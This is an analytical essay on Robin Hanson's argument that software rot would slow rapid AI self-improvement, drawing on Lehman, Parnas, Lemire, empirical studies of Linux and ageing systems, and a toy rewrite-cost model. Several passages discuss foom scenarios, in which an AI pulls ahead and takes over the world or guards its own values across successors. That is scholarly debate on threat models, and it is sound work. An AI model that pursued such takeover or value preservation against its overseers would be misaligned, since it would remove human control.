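# Robin Hanson's Software Rot Argument Against Rapid AI Self-Improvement

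## Software rot and the idea of an AI that rapidly improves itself

The economist Robin Hanson holds that systems that adapt to their circumstances tend to become fragile and harder to adapt again. In large computer programs, for example, each round of changes makes the next round harder, until the owners throw the program away and write a new one. An AI is also a program, so an AI that tried to repeatedly rewrite itself into a superintelligence would probably have the same problem, which is a reason to doubt that it could improve quickly and without end.

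Hanson is an associate professor at George Mason University. He did AI research at Lockheed and NASA before he turned to economics, according to the notes to the podcast interview *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (Filiatrault and Hanson, 2025). His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of brain emulations, which he calls ems. These are computer models of particular people's brains that behave as those people would.

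Most of Hanson's writing about rot concerns the first two steps of the argument, not the step to AI. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, a 2016 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he defends the general hypothesis against the computer scientist Daniel Lemire and does not discuss fast self-improvement. He makes the connection in another post, *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, where he describes the hope for a superintelligence that improves itself indefinitely and remarks that such visions "have not sufficiently considered system rot, among other issues". Any more detailed version of the step to AI is a reconstruction.

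### Rot, bit rot and technical debt

Software rot, in Hanson's sense, is the tendency of a program to become more fragile and harder to usefully change as people repeatedly modify it. The decay isn't physical. Hanson points out in *Rot*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, his podcast with the philosopher Agnes Callard, that a file can keep all its bits for a hundred years.

An online shop might have a small program that works out delivery charges. In the first version, every order costs £5 to deliver. The first change makes delivery free for orders above £50, which takes the programmer one line. Later changes add a surcharge for heavy goods, a separate rate for islands, free delivery for members, a Christmas offer and so on. Each goes in as another condition, and some also end up in the code that prints invoices and the code that handles refunds.

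The tenth change, which lets an order travel in two parcels, is no bigger an idea than the first. But the programmer has to decide whether the £50 threshold applies to the parcel or to the order, whether a heavy item in one parcel raises the charge on both, and what the shop owes a customer who sends back only one of them. The programmer then has to put the answers in three places and keep the nine older rules working. In the worst case, where every rule affects every other, the tenth change has to be consistent with nine earlier ones, and ten changes make 45 pairs. Good design keeps the number of interacting pairs well below that. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and his critics is about whether it can do so for decades.

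Programmers can fix this by refactoring, which means reorganising a program's internal structure without changing what it does. Here someone would gather the scattered conditions into one module that computes the delivery charge, and make the invoice and refund code use it. The eleventh change would then be easy again. Ottinger (2026), in *Why redesign doesn't happen (enough)*, imagines a similar repair, in which a programmer collects copied if-statements from all over a codebase and makes the code smaller and more uniform. But the repair changes 15 files, and any colleague already editing one of them would have to reconcile two sets of changes by hand. The programmer holds back to avoid imposing that work on everybody.

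Hanson writes in *What Makes Stuff Rot?* that refactoring can delay having to replace a whole system, but only for a while and at substantial cost. In the podcast, he tells Callard that refactoring is less effective when repeated. He gives no figures for either claim.

Bit rot is a different complaint. Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, uses the term for the failure of an unmaintained program because the systems around it have changed, as when an old application will not run on the latest version of Windows. If nobody touches the delivery program for ten years, it may stop working on the day the payment company alters its interface, although its own rules are no more tangled than before. The cure for bit rot is to update the program, and updating is what brings on rot in Hanson's sense. (Lemire blurs the terms himself when he refers to Hanson's "bit-rot conjecture".)

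Technical debt is the extra work that results later from changes made quickly, without sound design, tests or documentation. Lemire compares it to a student who learns just enough to pass the exam and has to go back to the material when they need to use it. The term implies that somebody took a shortcut, but Hanson expects software to rot even when nobody did. Scalable Path, the company behind the 2025 interview, distinguished the two in its write-up, *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, by saying that a team can reduce technical debt but can only manage rot or outlive it.

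That wording is the company's, and Hanson uses the terms more loosely. In a discussion of rot in *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, he warns that modern civilisation may be running up a technical debt. The distinction between rot and debt is still worth keeping, because a careful enough programmer, human or machine, need not take on much debt. If rot were only debt under another name, a careful AI could largely avoid it. Hanson claims that nobody knows a practical way to prevent rot in complex adaptive systems.

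### Lehman's law and Parnas's two causes

Software engineers had noticed much of this decades earlier. Meir Lehman, who studied successive releases of IBM's OS/360 with his colleague Laszlo Belady, proposed a law of increasing complexity in the 1970s: as a program in real use evolves, its complexity grows unless people work to maintain or reduce it. Under a companion law, such a program must keep changing or become steadily less useful. Lehman's law of increasing complexity still allows a program to stay in good condition as long as somebody pays for the upkeep. Hanson goes further, because he thinks that for most large systems the upkeep eventually costs more than starting over.

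In his 1994 conference lecture *Software Aging*, the computer scientist David Parnas gave the problem its medical vocabulary and named two causes. One is "lack of movement", the owners' failure to update a program as needs change. Parnas said that a program he built in 1960 would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but that nobody would use it. The other cause is "ignorant surgery", the damage that the updates themselves do. A program's designer usually starts from a simple concept, and anyone who understands it can find the places that a change must touch. Maintainers who do not understand the concept make changes that contradict it, so a reader then has to know both the original rules and the exceptions. After enough such changes, neither the designers nor the maintainers understand the program, and every further change takes longer and is more likely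 to introduce errors.

Hanson's claim resembles the second cause, but not exactly, because Parnas put much of the blame on ignorance, which can be remedied with better documentation, design reviews, and confining whatever is likely to change to a small part of the code. Still, he argued that software would age even at a firm that took every precaution, because designing for change means predicting which changes will come, and over the years some will break the original assumptions. This part of the lecture is closest to Hanson, who also traces rot to environments that the designers did not anticipate. Parnas was more hopeful, though, and thought that engineers could slow ageing and sometimes reverse its effects.

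Parnas drew his evidence from professional experience. He had heard of older products with more than 2,000 known, unrepaired bugs. He also recalled that observers in the industry's early years had documented systems in which each correction introduced, on average, more than one new error. These are bad cases, so they do not show how fast software typically decays.

### Recursive self-improvement and foom

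The view that Hanson opposes goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The process in which an AI improves the abilities it uses to make further improvements is now called recursive self-improvement.

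Good's argument makes such a loop plausible but does not establish how fast it would run. Suppose the first improvement takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Any number of improvements would then fit within two years. If each improvement instead takes twice as long as the one before, the first ten take 1,023 years. The loop's speed therefore depends on whether improvements get easier or harder as they accumulate, and software rot is a reason to expect them to get harder.

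Foom is the extreme case, in which very fast recursive self-improvement carries one AI far ahead of everyone else. Hanson described the scenario in a 2017 post, which Arjun Panickssery reprints in the collection *Our Future*. A small team with few resources by world standards finds a big innovation in the design of its AI, and the improved AI helps the team find several more. Within hours to months, the AI is better than the rest of the world combined at some key task, such as innovation or theft, and it uses that advantage to take over. Hanson stresses that a person can expect machines to become much smarter than humans, even soon, without believing any of this. He has long found it plausible that machines will eventually outdo people at nearly all mental tasks, but he doubts that one small project could get so far ahead of everyone else.

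He argued the point in a series of blog posts in late 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools in secret until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He then compared it to the real case of Douglas Engelbart, which came close. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computer tools could improve one another in this way, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team did not come to dominate any industry, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson explained that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community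 of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

Yudkowsky's answer was what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He focused mostly on this and on how early gains make later gains easier, and thought the two explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the idea, and did not see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools. These opening exchanges do not depend on software rot, but rot bears directly on recursivity because an AI that modifies its own code also inherits any harm the modification did.

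Hanson also has reasons for doubting foom that don't depend on software rot. In other posts in *Our Future*, he argues that innovation rarely comes in big lumps, that intelligence is a collection of many separate abilities that can't all be improved in one place, that the choice of overall design seldom makes a huge difference to an AI system, and that a small project would have to out-innovate the rest of the world, which is already trying its best.

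### When Hanson wrote about rot

- **2012:** In a blog post, Hanson describes the same tendency in human and animal brains, software, product design, species and individual cells.
- **2016:** *The Age of Em* applies the hypothesis to ems, which he expects to grow fragile with long experience.
- **2016, about the middle of the year:** *Why Does Software Rot?* answers Lemire's post of 3 July 2015 "almost a year" late. Hanson's reply rests on a distinction between a system's architecture, which is hard to change without changing the rest, and its content, which is easy to add to or change.
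- **After 2016:** *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, which refers back to *The Age of Em* as his first book, extends rot to firms, empires and legal systems and connects it with superintelligence.
- **August 2025:** In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, Hanson repeats that software systems rot and that people usually end up throwing them away.
- **Date uncertain:** *What Makes Stuff Rot?* asks whether worldwide institutions will decay as programs do, and the podcast episode *Rot* contains his fullest spoken account of how changes to software do their damage.

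## Why adapting a system can make it harder to change

Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that "systems that adapt to contexts tend to get more fragile and harder to readapt ..." He sees this tendency in brains, species and cells as well as in software. A fragile system breaks more easily when disturbed, while one that is hard to readapt takes more work to move to a new use, even if nothing breaks. Because Hanson describes only a tendency, one healthy old program does not contradict his claim. He has since made a large exception for generalist species, which seem to stay adaptable over eons although the organisms in them age. He suspects that staying adaptable is a heavy and continual burden, and that species which did not bear it died out.

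### Content and architecture

Hanson explains this tendency by distinguishing content, which people can easily add to or change, from architecture, which they can't change without changing the rest of the system. He grants that there is a spectrum between them. New content has to fit the existing architecture. As content accumulates, more depends on the architecture staying the same, and anyone who changes the architecture also has to change whatever depends on it.

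A hypothetical ticket agency keeps its database on one machine. Its programmers write ten programs that use the database, including one that sells seats, one that refunds them and one that prints the day's takings. They write each program on the assumption that there is only one copy of every record, that the program can lock a seat while the customer pays, and that booking numbers come from a single counter. These assumptions are all true, and writing the programs to work without them would waste time. Over the next ten years, the agency adds 390 more programs without much trouble.

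Then the agency outgrows its single machine and wants to spread the database over 1,000 servers. The seat and the customer's account may now be on different servers, so a sale has to update two machines consistently, and one of them may fail halfway through. The single counter becomes a bottleneck. If a server fails once in 1,000 days, a database on one machine goes down about every three years, but among 1,000 such servers about one fails every day. Suppose the new database takes 200 working days to build, and each existing program takes two days to check and repair. The move would have taken 220 days with ten programs, but it takes 1,000 with 400, even though the new architecture is the same.

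Every program suited the database its author wrote it for. Nobody took a shortcut, so the extra 780 days are not technical debt in the usual sense. The example also suggests where the fragility comes from, which Hanson's post does not explain. If the programmers repair 399 programs and overlook one, that one may sell the same seat twice.

### Design entrenchment

Hanson's post points to a related academic literature on how features of a design become entrenched. A main idea in this literature is generative entrenchment, which the philosopher William Wimsatt developed. *Engineering Design Principles in Natural and Artificial Systems* describes it as a process that stabilises some features of an evolving system as architecture. Body plans are the standard biological example. Genes that act early in an embryo's development set up structures that later development depends on, so mutations in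 them are likely to do more damage than mutations in genes that act late.

According to Keestra's *Anchoring Innovation with Generative Entrenchments* (2020), as more features come to depend on an entrenched one, it becomes more stable and more disruptive to change, but changes that build on it become faster. Hanson says little about this last effect in his post, though it matters a good deal for his dispute with Lemire. The same entrenchment can make a system grow faster than ever and make its core almost impossible to alter.

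Hanson returned to the subject a year later in *Entrenchit Happens*. He observes that mathematicians keep reusing the same tiny set of axioms out of an astronomical number of possible ones, and that most of the world shares the same basic computer architectures and features of legal systems. He thinks such practices persist because they are too much trouble to change. If he is right, a program's long life is poor evidence that it has stayed flexible, since people may keep it because replacing what depends on it would be too much trouble.

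One reader of that post thought axioms were a bad example. Mathematicians can interpret one system of axioms inside another and carry their results across. They find it much harder to move to new concepts, because they have expressed so much earlier work in the old ones. Programmers do something similar to translating between axioms when they write a compatibility layer, which lets old programs run on a new system. The layer reduces the work of changing architecture but doesn't eliminate it.

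### Lemire's counterexamples

Lemire's July 2015 post restates the hypothesis as a law that any software system "is bound to decline over time". This is a stronger claim than Hanson's and easier to refute, but Lemire's examples also pose a problem for Hanson's weaker one.

Lemire's main example is the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that manages the hardware and shares it among programs. Linus Torvalds wrote it for PCs with Intel's 386 processor. After decades of heavy updating, it runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones, and Lemire calls it thousands of times more flexible than the original. Programmers have patched the web server Apache so much that its name is a pun on "patchy". In Java, Lemire uses a library interface that dates from 1998 or earlier and has, in his view, become more flexible with each revision. He says the same of the Oracle database. Some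 companies are replacing it because its designers did not plan for thousands of servers, but he does not think that Oracle has got worse or that its engineers can't keep up.

He also makes an economic argument that if old software grew inflexible, every start-up would have to rewrite its database engine and web server before using them, which would cost millions. Instead, start-ups use both off the shelf. This is strong evidence that old software stays useful, but weaker evidence against Hanson, because a start-up normally adds content to an old database and doesn't need to redesign it.

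Lemire also explains how programmers cope with large systems. By 2015 the Linux kernel had over 20 million lines from more than 14,000 contributors, far more code than anyone could remember. Modularity lets programmers look at one part at a time. If a phone has no sound, the fault is probably in the sound driver, which may have only a few thousand lines. Abstraction, a more sophisticated form of modularity, lets a programmer write a music player without knowing how the sound chip works. Test frameworks and version control help ensure that updates improve the software.

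He concedes that abstractions leak. A mistake at a low level can produce wrong results at every level above it, and he thinks this may be a fundamental limit on software. The ticket agency would have a similar problem, because a layer between its programs and its database could hide which server holds a record, but not that a sale can now fail halfway.

Lemire says people keep writing new systems partly because programmers, especially young ones, like to start from scratch. They like it partly because writing code is more fun than reading it. He says good programmers write as little new code as they can. He also mentions technical debt and competition between software libraries, in which new libraries try to beat old ones by building on new ideas.

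Finally, Lemire argues that if updates damage software, researchers should be able to measure its "software age", there should be a limit to how many modifications a program can take, and aggressively developed programs should age faster than ones people rarely touch. He believes the opposite. Asking for a measurement is fair, but comparing busy and quiet projects would not be a clean test. Lemire himself says that the best projects attract the most updates, so a busy project may be in good condition because it was well designed from the start.

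### Hanson's reply

Hanson answers that Lemire's examples seem to have grown old and large because their core architecture did not change. When an architecture suits a stable problem, people can keep building on it for a long time, since starting a competitor from scratch is too much trouble. When a new approach or environment needs a different architecture, the owners of a large system mostly have to start over. He thinks this is probably why some companies are leaving Oracle. He also can't accept that the self-indulgence of the young is the only reason anybody starts again, because it happens far too often. (Lemire had not said it was the only one.)

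This reply is weak because it fits almost any outcome. Whether a program lasts or its owners replace it, how well its architecture suited the problem can explain the result. The reply is weaker still if architecture just means whatever is hard to change, because then no architecture could be easy to change. Issawiki's *Architecture*, a page of notes on the term in discussions of AI, records another version of Hanson's distinction, in which content is a system's small modular features and architecture is its most important and least modular ones. The notes express uncertainty about how to tell the two apart.

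Still, part of the claim can be tested, because it isn't true by definition that an architecture gets harder to change as content accumulates. A researcher could identify the architecture in advance, for instance as the parts that most other parts depend on, and then check whether similar changes to those parts take more work as the system grows.

In early 1995, Linux's developers decided to support three more families of processor and moved the code specific to the Intel 386 out of the main kernel into its own directory, according to Godfrey and Tu's *Evolution in Open Source Software*. That looks like a change of architecture, so Hanson's picture of a fixed core is too simple. But Linux was still small. Version 1.0, released the year before, had about 165,000 lines of code, compared with 2.2 million in January 2000. Hanson's account allows for early changes like this one, so a comparable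 change at 20 million lines would be much better evidence for Lemire.

### Telephone switches, Linux and C

Andre Vellino, a reader commenting on Lemire's post, wrote that Hanson's law was certainly true of the telephone switches made by Nortel, a Canadian equipment company. The switching software became more brittle as it grew, because nearly everything in it depended on everything else. In response, Nortel did a lot of refactoring, which one director compared to changing the wheels on a moving truck. Programmers under pressure to deliver a feature would copy a colleague's code for a similar one and modify only the parts they understood, so they copied hidden bugs too. Vellino concluded that the law holds for software that isn't modular. If he is right, rot results from how people build some systems rather than from adaptation itself.

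Another commenter, Alex, disputed that Linux had become more flexible. In the earliest versions, a developer could simply change an interface, but now the developer has to consider hundreds of device drivers, a vast number of installed copies that nobody will upgrade, and thousands of programmers who expect the old way. Lemire replied that inexperienced students of his had written Linux modules, that the kernel runs on everything from televisions to supercomputers, and that keeping old interfaces is a choice, since Apple just breaks them. Both can be right about Linux, because by flexibility Lemire means how many uses the system has, while Alex means how easy it is to change the parts others rely on. Hanson's hypothesis is closer to what Alex means.

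Ben Babcock wondered how much of the original Linux or Apache code survives. Lemire thought probably very little, and added that most code he has maintained for years has gone through many piecemeal rewrites. This challenges Hanson's argument if the rewrites reach the architecture, but they may not, because programmers can replace every line behind an interface without changing the interface.

A reader of Hanson's post distinguished two causes of inflexibility that Hanson tends to conflate. An architecture may lose flexibility as its maintainers modify it to support particular content, or it may never have been flexible enough for the new task. Generic programming, which means writing code that works for many types of data, is ugly in C because the language's designers did not provide for it, not because later hacks spoiled the language. Oracle's trouble with thousands of servers looks similar.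 If so, it is not a sign of decay, since Oracle would have had the same trouble on the day of its release. Accumulated content still makes the problem worse, because an unsuitable architecture is easy to replace when nothing has been built on it.

### Measurements of ageing software

If growing programs get harder to extend, their growth should slow down, and earlier studies by Lehman and others had mostly found that it did. Godfrey and Tu expected the same of Linux. They measured 96 versions of the kernel and found that its growth was speeding up. For the development versions, the number of lines of code, leaving out comments and blank lines, followed the curve

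Y = 0.21X² + 252X + 90,055

where X is the number of days since version 1.0. The fit is very close (R² = 0.997). On this curve Linux was gaining about 250 lines a day in March 1994 and over 1,100 a day by January 2000.

This growth supports Lemire less than it seems to, because lines of code do not measure the effort a change takes. Linux started with one programmer, and by 2000 more than 300 people were credited with significant contributions, so the total could have accelerated even if each person's work was getting harder. Drivers also made up more than 60% of the code, and a driver is largely independent of other drivers and of the rest of the kernel. The core subsystems were only a small part. In Hanson's terms, developers were mostly adding content. Godfrey and Tu also mention that the maintainers of the programming language Perl had begun a massive redesign of its core because they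 considered it almost unmaintainable.

Robles, Amor and colleagues (2005) examined a wider range of free software and found accelerating growth only in exceptional cases, while many systems grew steadily. Their result shows that Linux, Lemire's favourite example, is not typical, but it otherwise gives Hanson's argument little support, because steady growth isn't a slowdown either.

In *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, Israeli and Feitelson directly measured complexity in 810 versions of the kernel released between 1994 and 2008. They used McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function, a named unit of code in a C program. A function with no branches scores 1, and each if-statement adds 1. The share of functions that scored above 10, McCabe's threshold for concern, fell from 15% in version 1.0 to about 8%. The average also fell,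 mainly because developers had added many small functions. But the number of functions that scored 50 or more rose from 15 to 400. These were still a tiny fraction of the total, and the most extreme were usually in code for particular processors and devices, where they probably do less harm to the rest of the kernel.

The worst function in the data set had a McCabe score of almost 600 because it had a separate branch for each kind of request. The score fell to 6 when the developers replaced the branches with a lookup table. Refactoring can evidently remove a great deal of complexity within a function. But McCabe's measure is calculated for one function at a time, and Hanson's mechanism is about dependence between parts, so a kernel full of tidy functions could still be very hard to redesign.

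Researchers had proposed something closer to a software age well before Lemire asked for one. Godfrey and Tu describe how Eick and colleagues studied a large telephone switching system and treated it as a bad sign if repairs commonly required changes to many files. The method needs detailed repair records, which Godfrey and Tu did not have for Linux.

The management researcher Alan MacCormack has studied how the components of a program depend on each other, and Swizec summarises some of the results in *Empirical evidence for code modularity*. The code started out messy and became more modular over time. Loosely coupled components eventually stopped changing, while tightly coupled ones kept changing and were nearly impossible to remove. This supports Hanson's idea that a core from a system's early days limits what people can do later, except that although they can't remove the core, developers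 edit it all the time.

Tiwana and Safadi ran the broadest test so far in *Atrophy in Aging Systems* (2024), analysing 1,354 systems with 190 million lines of code and 19 million changes over 25 years. They found that ageing systems suffer from what they call atrophy, which stunts further development, makes the systems more prone to bugs and drives developers away. Small increases in modularity counteract it, but less effectively as a system gets older. Architectural improvements therefore slow atrophy without stopping it, and the advice to organisations is to plan to phase their systems out eventually.

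This is close to Hanson's position, and the sample is too large to dismiss as a few badly run projects. It also partly meets Lemire's demand for a measurement. The causes are harder to establish. Developers may leave a program because it is finished or because a better rival has appeared, and a program without developers will change less and collect bugs whatever the state of its code. A pattern across 1,354 systems can also have exceptions.

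Linux may have escaped software rot, but this has taken a lot of work. *A Time Series Analysis of Assertions in the Linux Kernel* (2024) notes that researchers have seen the kernel as a prime example of Lehman's laws, and that its developers refactor it continuously and heavily. In *Synchronizing Development Teams with Drifting Software Systems* (2026), Tiwana and Safadi studied 1,303 open-source systems. They separate changes inside modules from changes to the connections between modules, which is close to Hanson's distinction between content and architecture. They regard architectural drift as inevitable, but found that projects can keep evolving if the team's structure continues to match the software's.

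Hanson accepts that people sometimes stop a program from ageing, mostly when it is small and simple, when its environment is stable, or when they put enormous effort into redesigning it. Linux plausibly belongs in the last group. These exceptions make his hypothesis harder to refute, but according to Scalable Path, he also makes the more definite claim that very few systems survive for 40 to 50 years without a complete replacement. Torvalds announced Linux in August 1991, so it will turn 40 in 2031.

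## From rotting software to slower AI self-improvement

Hanson connects rot with superintelligence in a short paragraph of *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He writes that some people imagine researchers will soon discover a simple and powerful general learning algorithm and use it to make an eternal, extremely consistent mind. This mind would have no internal conflicts, preserve its values, be able to improve itself indefinitely, and rule the universe at least until it met its alien equivalent. Hanson expects that these people have not thought enough about rot.

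Hanson describes a mind that improves itself forever, but foom doesn't require that. An AI that pulled ahead of everyone else within months and decayed over the next century would be consistent with everything he says here. His remark counts against fast self-improvement only if rot would set in during those months. It might, because rot depends on how often a program changes, not on its age. Hanson thinks very few systems survive 40 to 50 years without a complete replacement, and an AI that changed its own code 100 times as fast as people do would make that many years' worth of changes in five or six months.

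The whole argument might then go as follows. This is a reconstruction, and the steps are not Hanson's own wording:

1. Large systems tend to rot as people repeatedly adapt them.
2. An AI that kept improving itself would be a large system of this kind.
3. Nobody can prevent rot cheaply.
4. Replacing a rotten system is slow or costly.
5. So an AI is unlikely to keep improving itself quickly for long.

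The atrophy that Tiwana and Safadi measured in 1,354 ageing systems is good evidence that large systems tend to rot, and Lemire's example, Linux, is probably an exception. But all of those systems were written mostly by people, and it matters why they rotted. In the Minds Almost Meeting episode on rot, Hanson's explanation is that adapting a program to something new usually means making matching changes in several parts. Afterwards, anyone who changes one part has to change the others to match. Callard asks why programmers don't make changes in a way that avoids this dependence. Hanson calls it a deep question and doubts he can answer it well, though he thinks the pattern is intuitively clear to anyone who has written a lot of software.

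Without an answer, we can't easily tell how far the pattern extends to AI programmers. Some dependence comes from the task. An online shop that splits orders into two parcels has to decide how refunds work, whoever writes the code. Other dependence comes from haste or poor memory, as when a programmer puts the same rule in three places, and an AI might avoid much of that.

### Would a self-improving AI be the kind of system that rots?

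Hanson thinks some software doesn't rot. He tells Callard that code for handling matrices (rectangular arrays of numbers) can still work after decades because mathematicians aren't tempted to redefine a matrix. If an AI's intelligence came from a short general learning algorithm, the part it had to rewrite might be more like a matrix library than a bank's accounting system.

The people Hanson criticises expect such an algorithm, but he doesn't, because he thinks intelligence is a collection of many separate abilities. The rot argument therefore depends on one of his other reasons for doubting foom, and it will do little to persuade anyone who rejects his view of intelligence.

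Today's AI systems are only partly ordinary software. A large language model is a network of billions of numbers, which its developers set by training it on data, and whether such a network can rot is a separate question. But the code that trains and runs it is ordinary software, as are the tools that prepare the data and test the results, and developers keep changing all of them.

### The cost of preventing rot

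Hanson's argument that preventing rot takes a lot of resources comes from his exception for generalist species. If Earth's changing environment made all species age at similar rates, he reasons, life would have become steadily worse at adapting and would eventually die out. If a few species had stayed unchanged in stable "gardens", all life would eventually descend from them, and a species would die out sooner the longer ago its ancestors had left the garden. He sees neither pattern, although specialised species do seem to go extinct more easily.

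One possible explanation for the generalists is that they evolved powerful design principles that people don't know yet. If so, engineers might learn to prevent rot without large sacrifices. But Hanson asks why the same principles haven't also stopped individual animals from ageing. He therefore prefers the explanation that the survivors have made large sacrifices all along, and adds that species that didn't make them may have done better for a while before losing out.

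The biology is uncertain. One reader replied that a specialist may go extinct because it is far from the next viable form, not because its genes have become harder to adapt, and asked how anyone could distinguish Hanson's theory from luck. Even if Hanson is right, his explanation poses a problem for the argument against foom. A species that saves on upkeep and wins for a while eventually loses because it still has rivals to replace it, but an AI that did the same might need to win only once.

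The word "cheaply" is also relative to human labour. Hanson's "crazy amounts of redesign effort" might be routine for an AI that can run thousands of copies of itself. He also tells Callard that the standard way to avoid rot is to find a more general structure that covers both the old cases and the new one, but that people typically don't bother because the search is hard. An AI could search for much longer. But an AI racing against rivals would have the same reason as a human team to put the work off.

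Another reader mentioned Urbit, a project to rebuild computing on new foundations, which limits how many times its lowest layers can change. Each layer's version number starts high and drops by one with every change, towards zero, until the layer is effectively frozen. This protects whatever programmers build on top. But it would not help recursive self-improvement much if the biggest gains came from changing the lowest layers.

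### Rewrites and successors

In the 2025 interview, Hanson was sceptical of complete rewrites because, Scalable Path reports, the live system keeps evolving while the replacement lags behind. The programmer Simon Willison describes how this happens. The old system's maintainers know it will be replaced, so they add new features with as little effort as possible. The team building the new system starts quickly, then discovers that nobody fully understands what the old one does. After months or years with nothing to show, the team comes under pressure to launch a replacement that does only part of the job.

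The host, Damien Filiatrault, suggested the "strangler" pattern, in which programmers replace an old system piece by piece until nothing of it remains. Hanson agreed that this works but thought it only delayed the inevitable. It isn't clear what would still be inevitable once every old part is gone. A reader of *More Than Death, Fear Decay* similarly complained that Hanson's argument depends on what one counts as a single system. Modern Linux systems still contain utilities with code from early Unix, and when a company goes bankrupt, its competitors often buy pieces of it.

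The most serious objection is that an AI could build a new AI instead of continually patching itself. The new AI could then build another, so no single program would have to last very long. I. J. Good's original argument was about machines designing better machines.

Some of Hanson's own remarks support this objection. In *What Makes Stuff Rot?*, another post on Overcoming Bias, he observes that whole competitive fields often improve while each competitor rises and then falls. In the notes to *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, he says that half the companies in the S&P 500 were not in it 20 years ago, that society stays healthy by replacing old firms, and that software may need to be replaced in the same way. He also told Callard that Google basically rewrites all its software every three years. If that is even roughly true, an organisation can stay near the front of its industry for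 decades while repeatedly replacing its programs.

AI developers already work partly this way. They usually train each new generation of large language model from random starting values, although smaller updates often continue from an existing network. But they reuse much of the training code, data and tools, and these can rot even if the network is new.

A biologist replying to Hanson pointed out that successors also have a statistical advantage. A system that survives by repairing itself needs every repair to work, while a lineage that survives by copying needs only one good copy. If each repair has a 10% chance of failing fatally, a system has about a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 repairs. If an AI builds 50 successors, each with only a 10% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is about 99.5%. The comparison assumes that failures are independent and the AI can tell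 which successor is sound.

That last assumption may be the hardest to satisfy. An AI that wanted to preserve its values, like the eternal mind Hanson describes, would have to check that its successor shared them before handing over. Another reader proposed that AIs could avoid rot through something like sexual reproduction, in which two or more parents mix their core algorithms and selection removes the inflexible children. But selection needs variation among the children, and an AI that wanted to keep its values might not want much variation.

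Hanson worries in *What Makes Stuff Rot?* that worldwide institutions will face little outside competition, and that if they also suppress dissent, they could last a very long time while decaying badly. An AI that had taken over the world would be in the same position. His ideas about rot may therefore be a better reason to doubt that an AI would keep improving after taking over than to doubt that it could take over.

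### A toy model of rot and rewriting

A simple model can show how much difference rewriting makes. It is only an illustration and is not Hanson's. Suppose that the nth change to a program since its last rewrite costs c(1 + an) days of work, where c is the cost of a change to a fresh program and a is the rate at which the program rots. A rewrite costs R days and returns n to zero. If the owner rewrites the program after every N changes, the average cost per change is about

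c + caN/2 + R/N

The middle term is the cost of rot, which grows the longer the owner waits to rewrite. The last term is the cost of the rewrite, spread over the N changes. The total is lowest when N = √(2R/(ca)), which makes the average cost about c + √(2Rca).

| Case | c (days) | a | R (days) | Changes between rewrites | Average cost per change (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human programmers | 1 | 0.01 | 200 | 200 | 3 |
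| Larger rewrite | 1 | 0.01 | 800 | 400 | 5 |
| AI makes all work 100 times cheaper | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2 | 200 | 0.03 |
| AI makes only the changes cheaper | 0.01 | 0.01 | 200 | 2,000 | 0.21 |
| AI makes all work 10 times cheaper but writes messier code | 0.1 | 0.04 | 20 | 100 | 0.5 |

With human programmers, rot and rewriting raise the work needed for each change from one day to three. It stays at three days however long the owner keeps changing the software, so rot slows progress by a constant factor but doesn't stop it. An AI that did all the work 100 times as fast, including the rewriting, would be slowed by the same factor and would still make changes 100 times as fast as the human programmers.

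The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that the time per change rises in a straight line. Scalable Path's write-up says that new features make later changes "exponentially harder". If each change made the next one take 1% longer, the thousandth change without a rewrite would take more than 20,000 days. But an owner who rewrote the program about every 130 changes would spend an average of only 3.6 days per change, including the time for rewrites.

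Rot does more harm if rewrites get bigger as the program learns to do more. Suppose R grows from 200 to 800 days, in human terms, while the AI becomes twice as fast at everything. The average change then takes 2.5 days instead of three, so self-improvement is still accelerating. If the AI becomes only 1.5 times as fast, the average rises to 3.3 days and self-improvement slows down. Hanson's conclusion could therefore be right, but only if the software rots and the work needed to rewrite it grows quickly compared with the AI's abilities.

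The model also leaves out the calendar time a rewrite takes. Thousands of AI programmers might write a new program in an afternoon, but training a new network can take a data centre weeks or months.

### Does AI-written code rot faster?

In the model, this is the question of whether AI raises *a*. In Pluralistic's *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026), Cory Doctorow describes code in general as a brittle machine that needs "increasingly heroic measures" to keep it working and that eventually wears out and needs refactoring from top to bottom. He also distinguishes writing code from software engineering. An AI that is much better at writing code than at software engineering would produce a lot of code that somebody later has to maintain.

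This is an opinion, not a measurement. A proper test would follow large AI-written programs through years of changes, and AI agents that can write such programs haven't existed long enough. But even if AI-written code turned out to be quite bad, that would not prove Hanson right. In the last row of the table, the AI's code rots four times as fast as a person's, and the average change still costs a sixth as much.

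### The speed of AI research in 2026

There is better evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research as a whole. The most detailed is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

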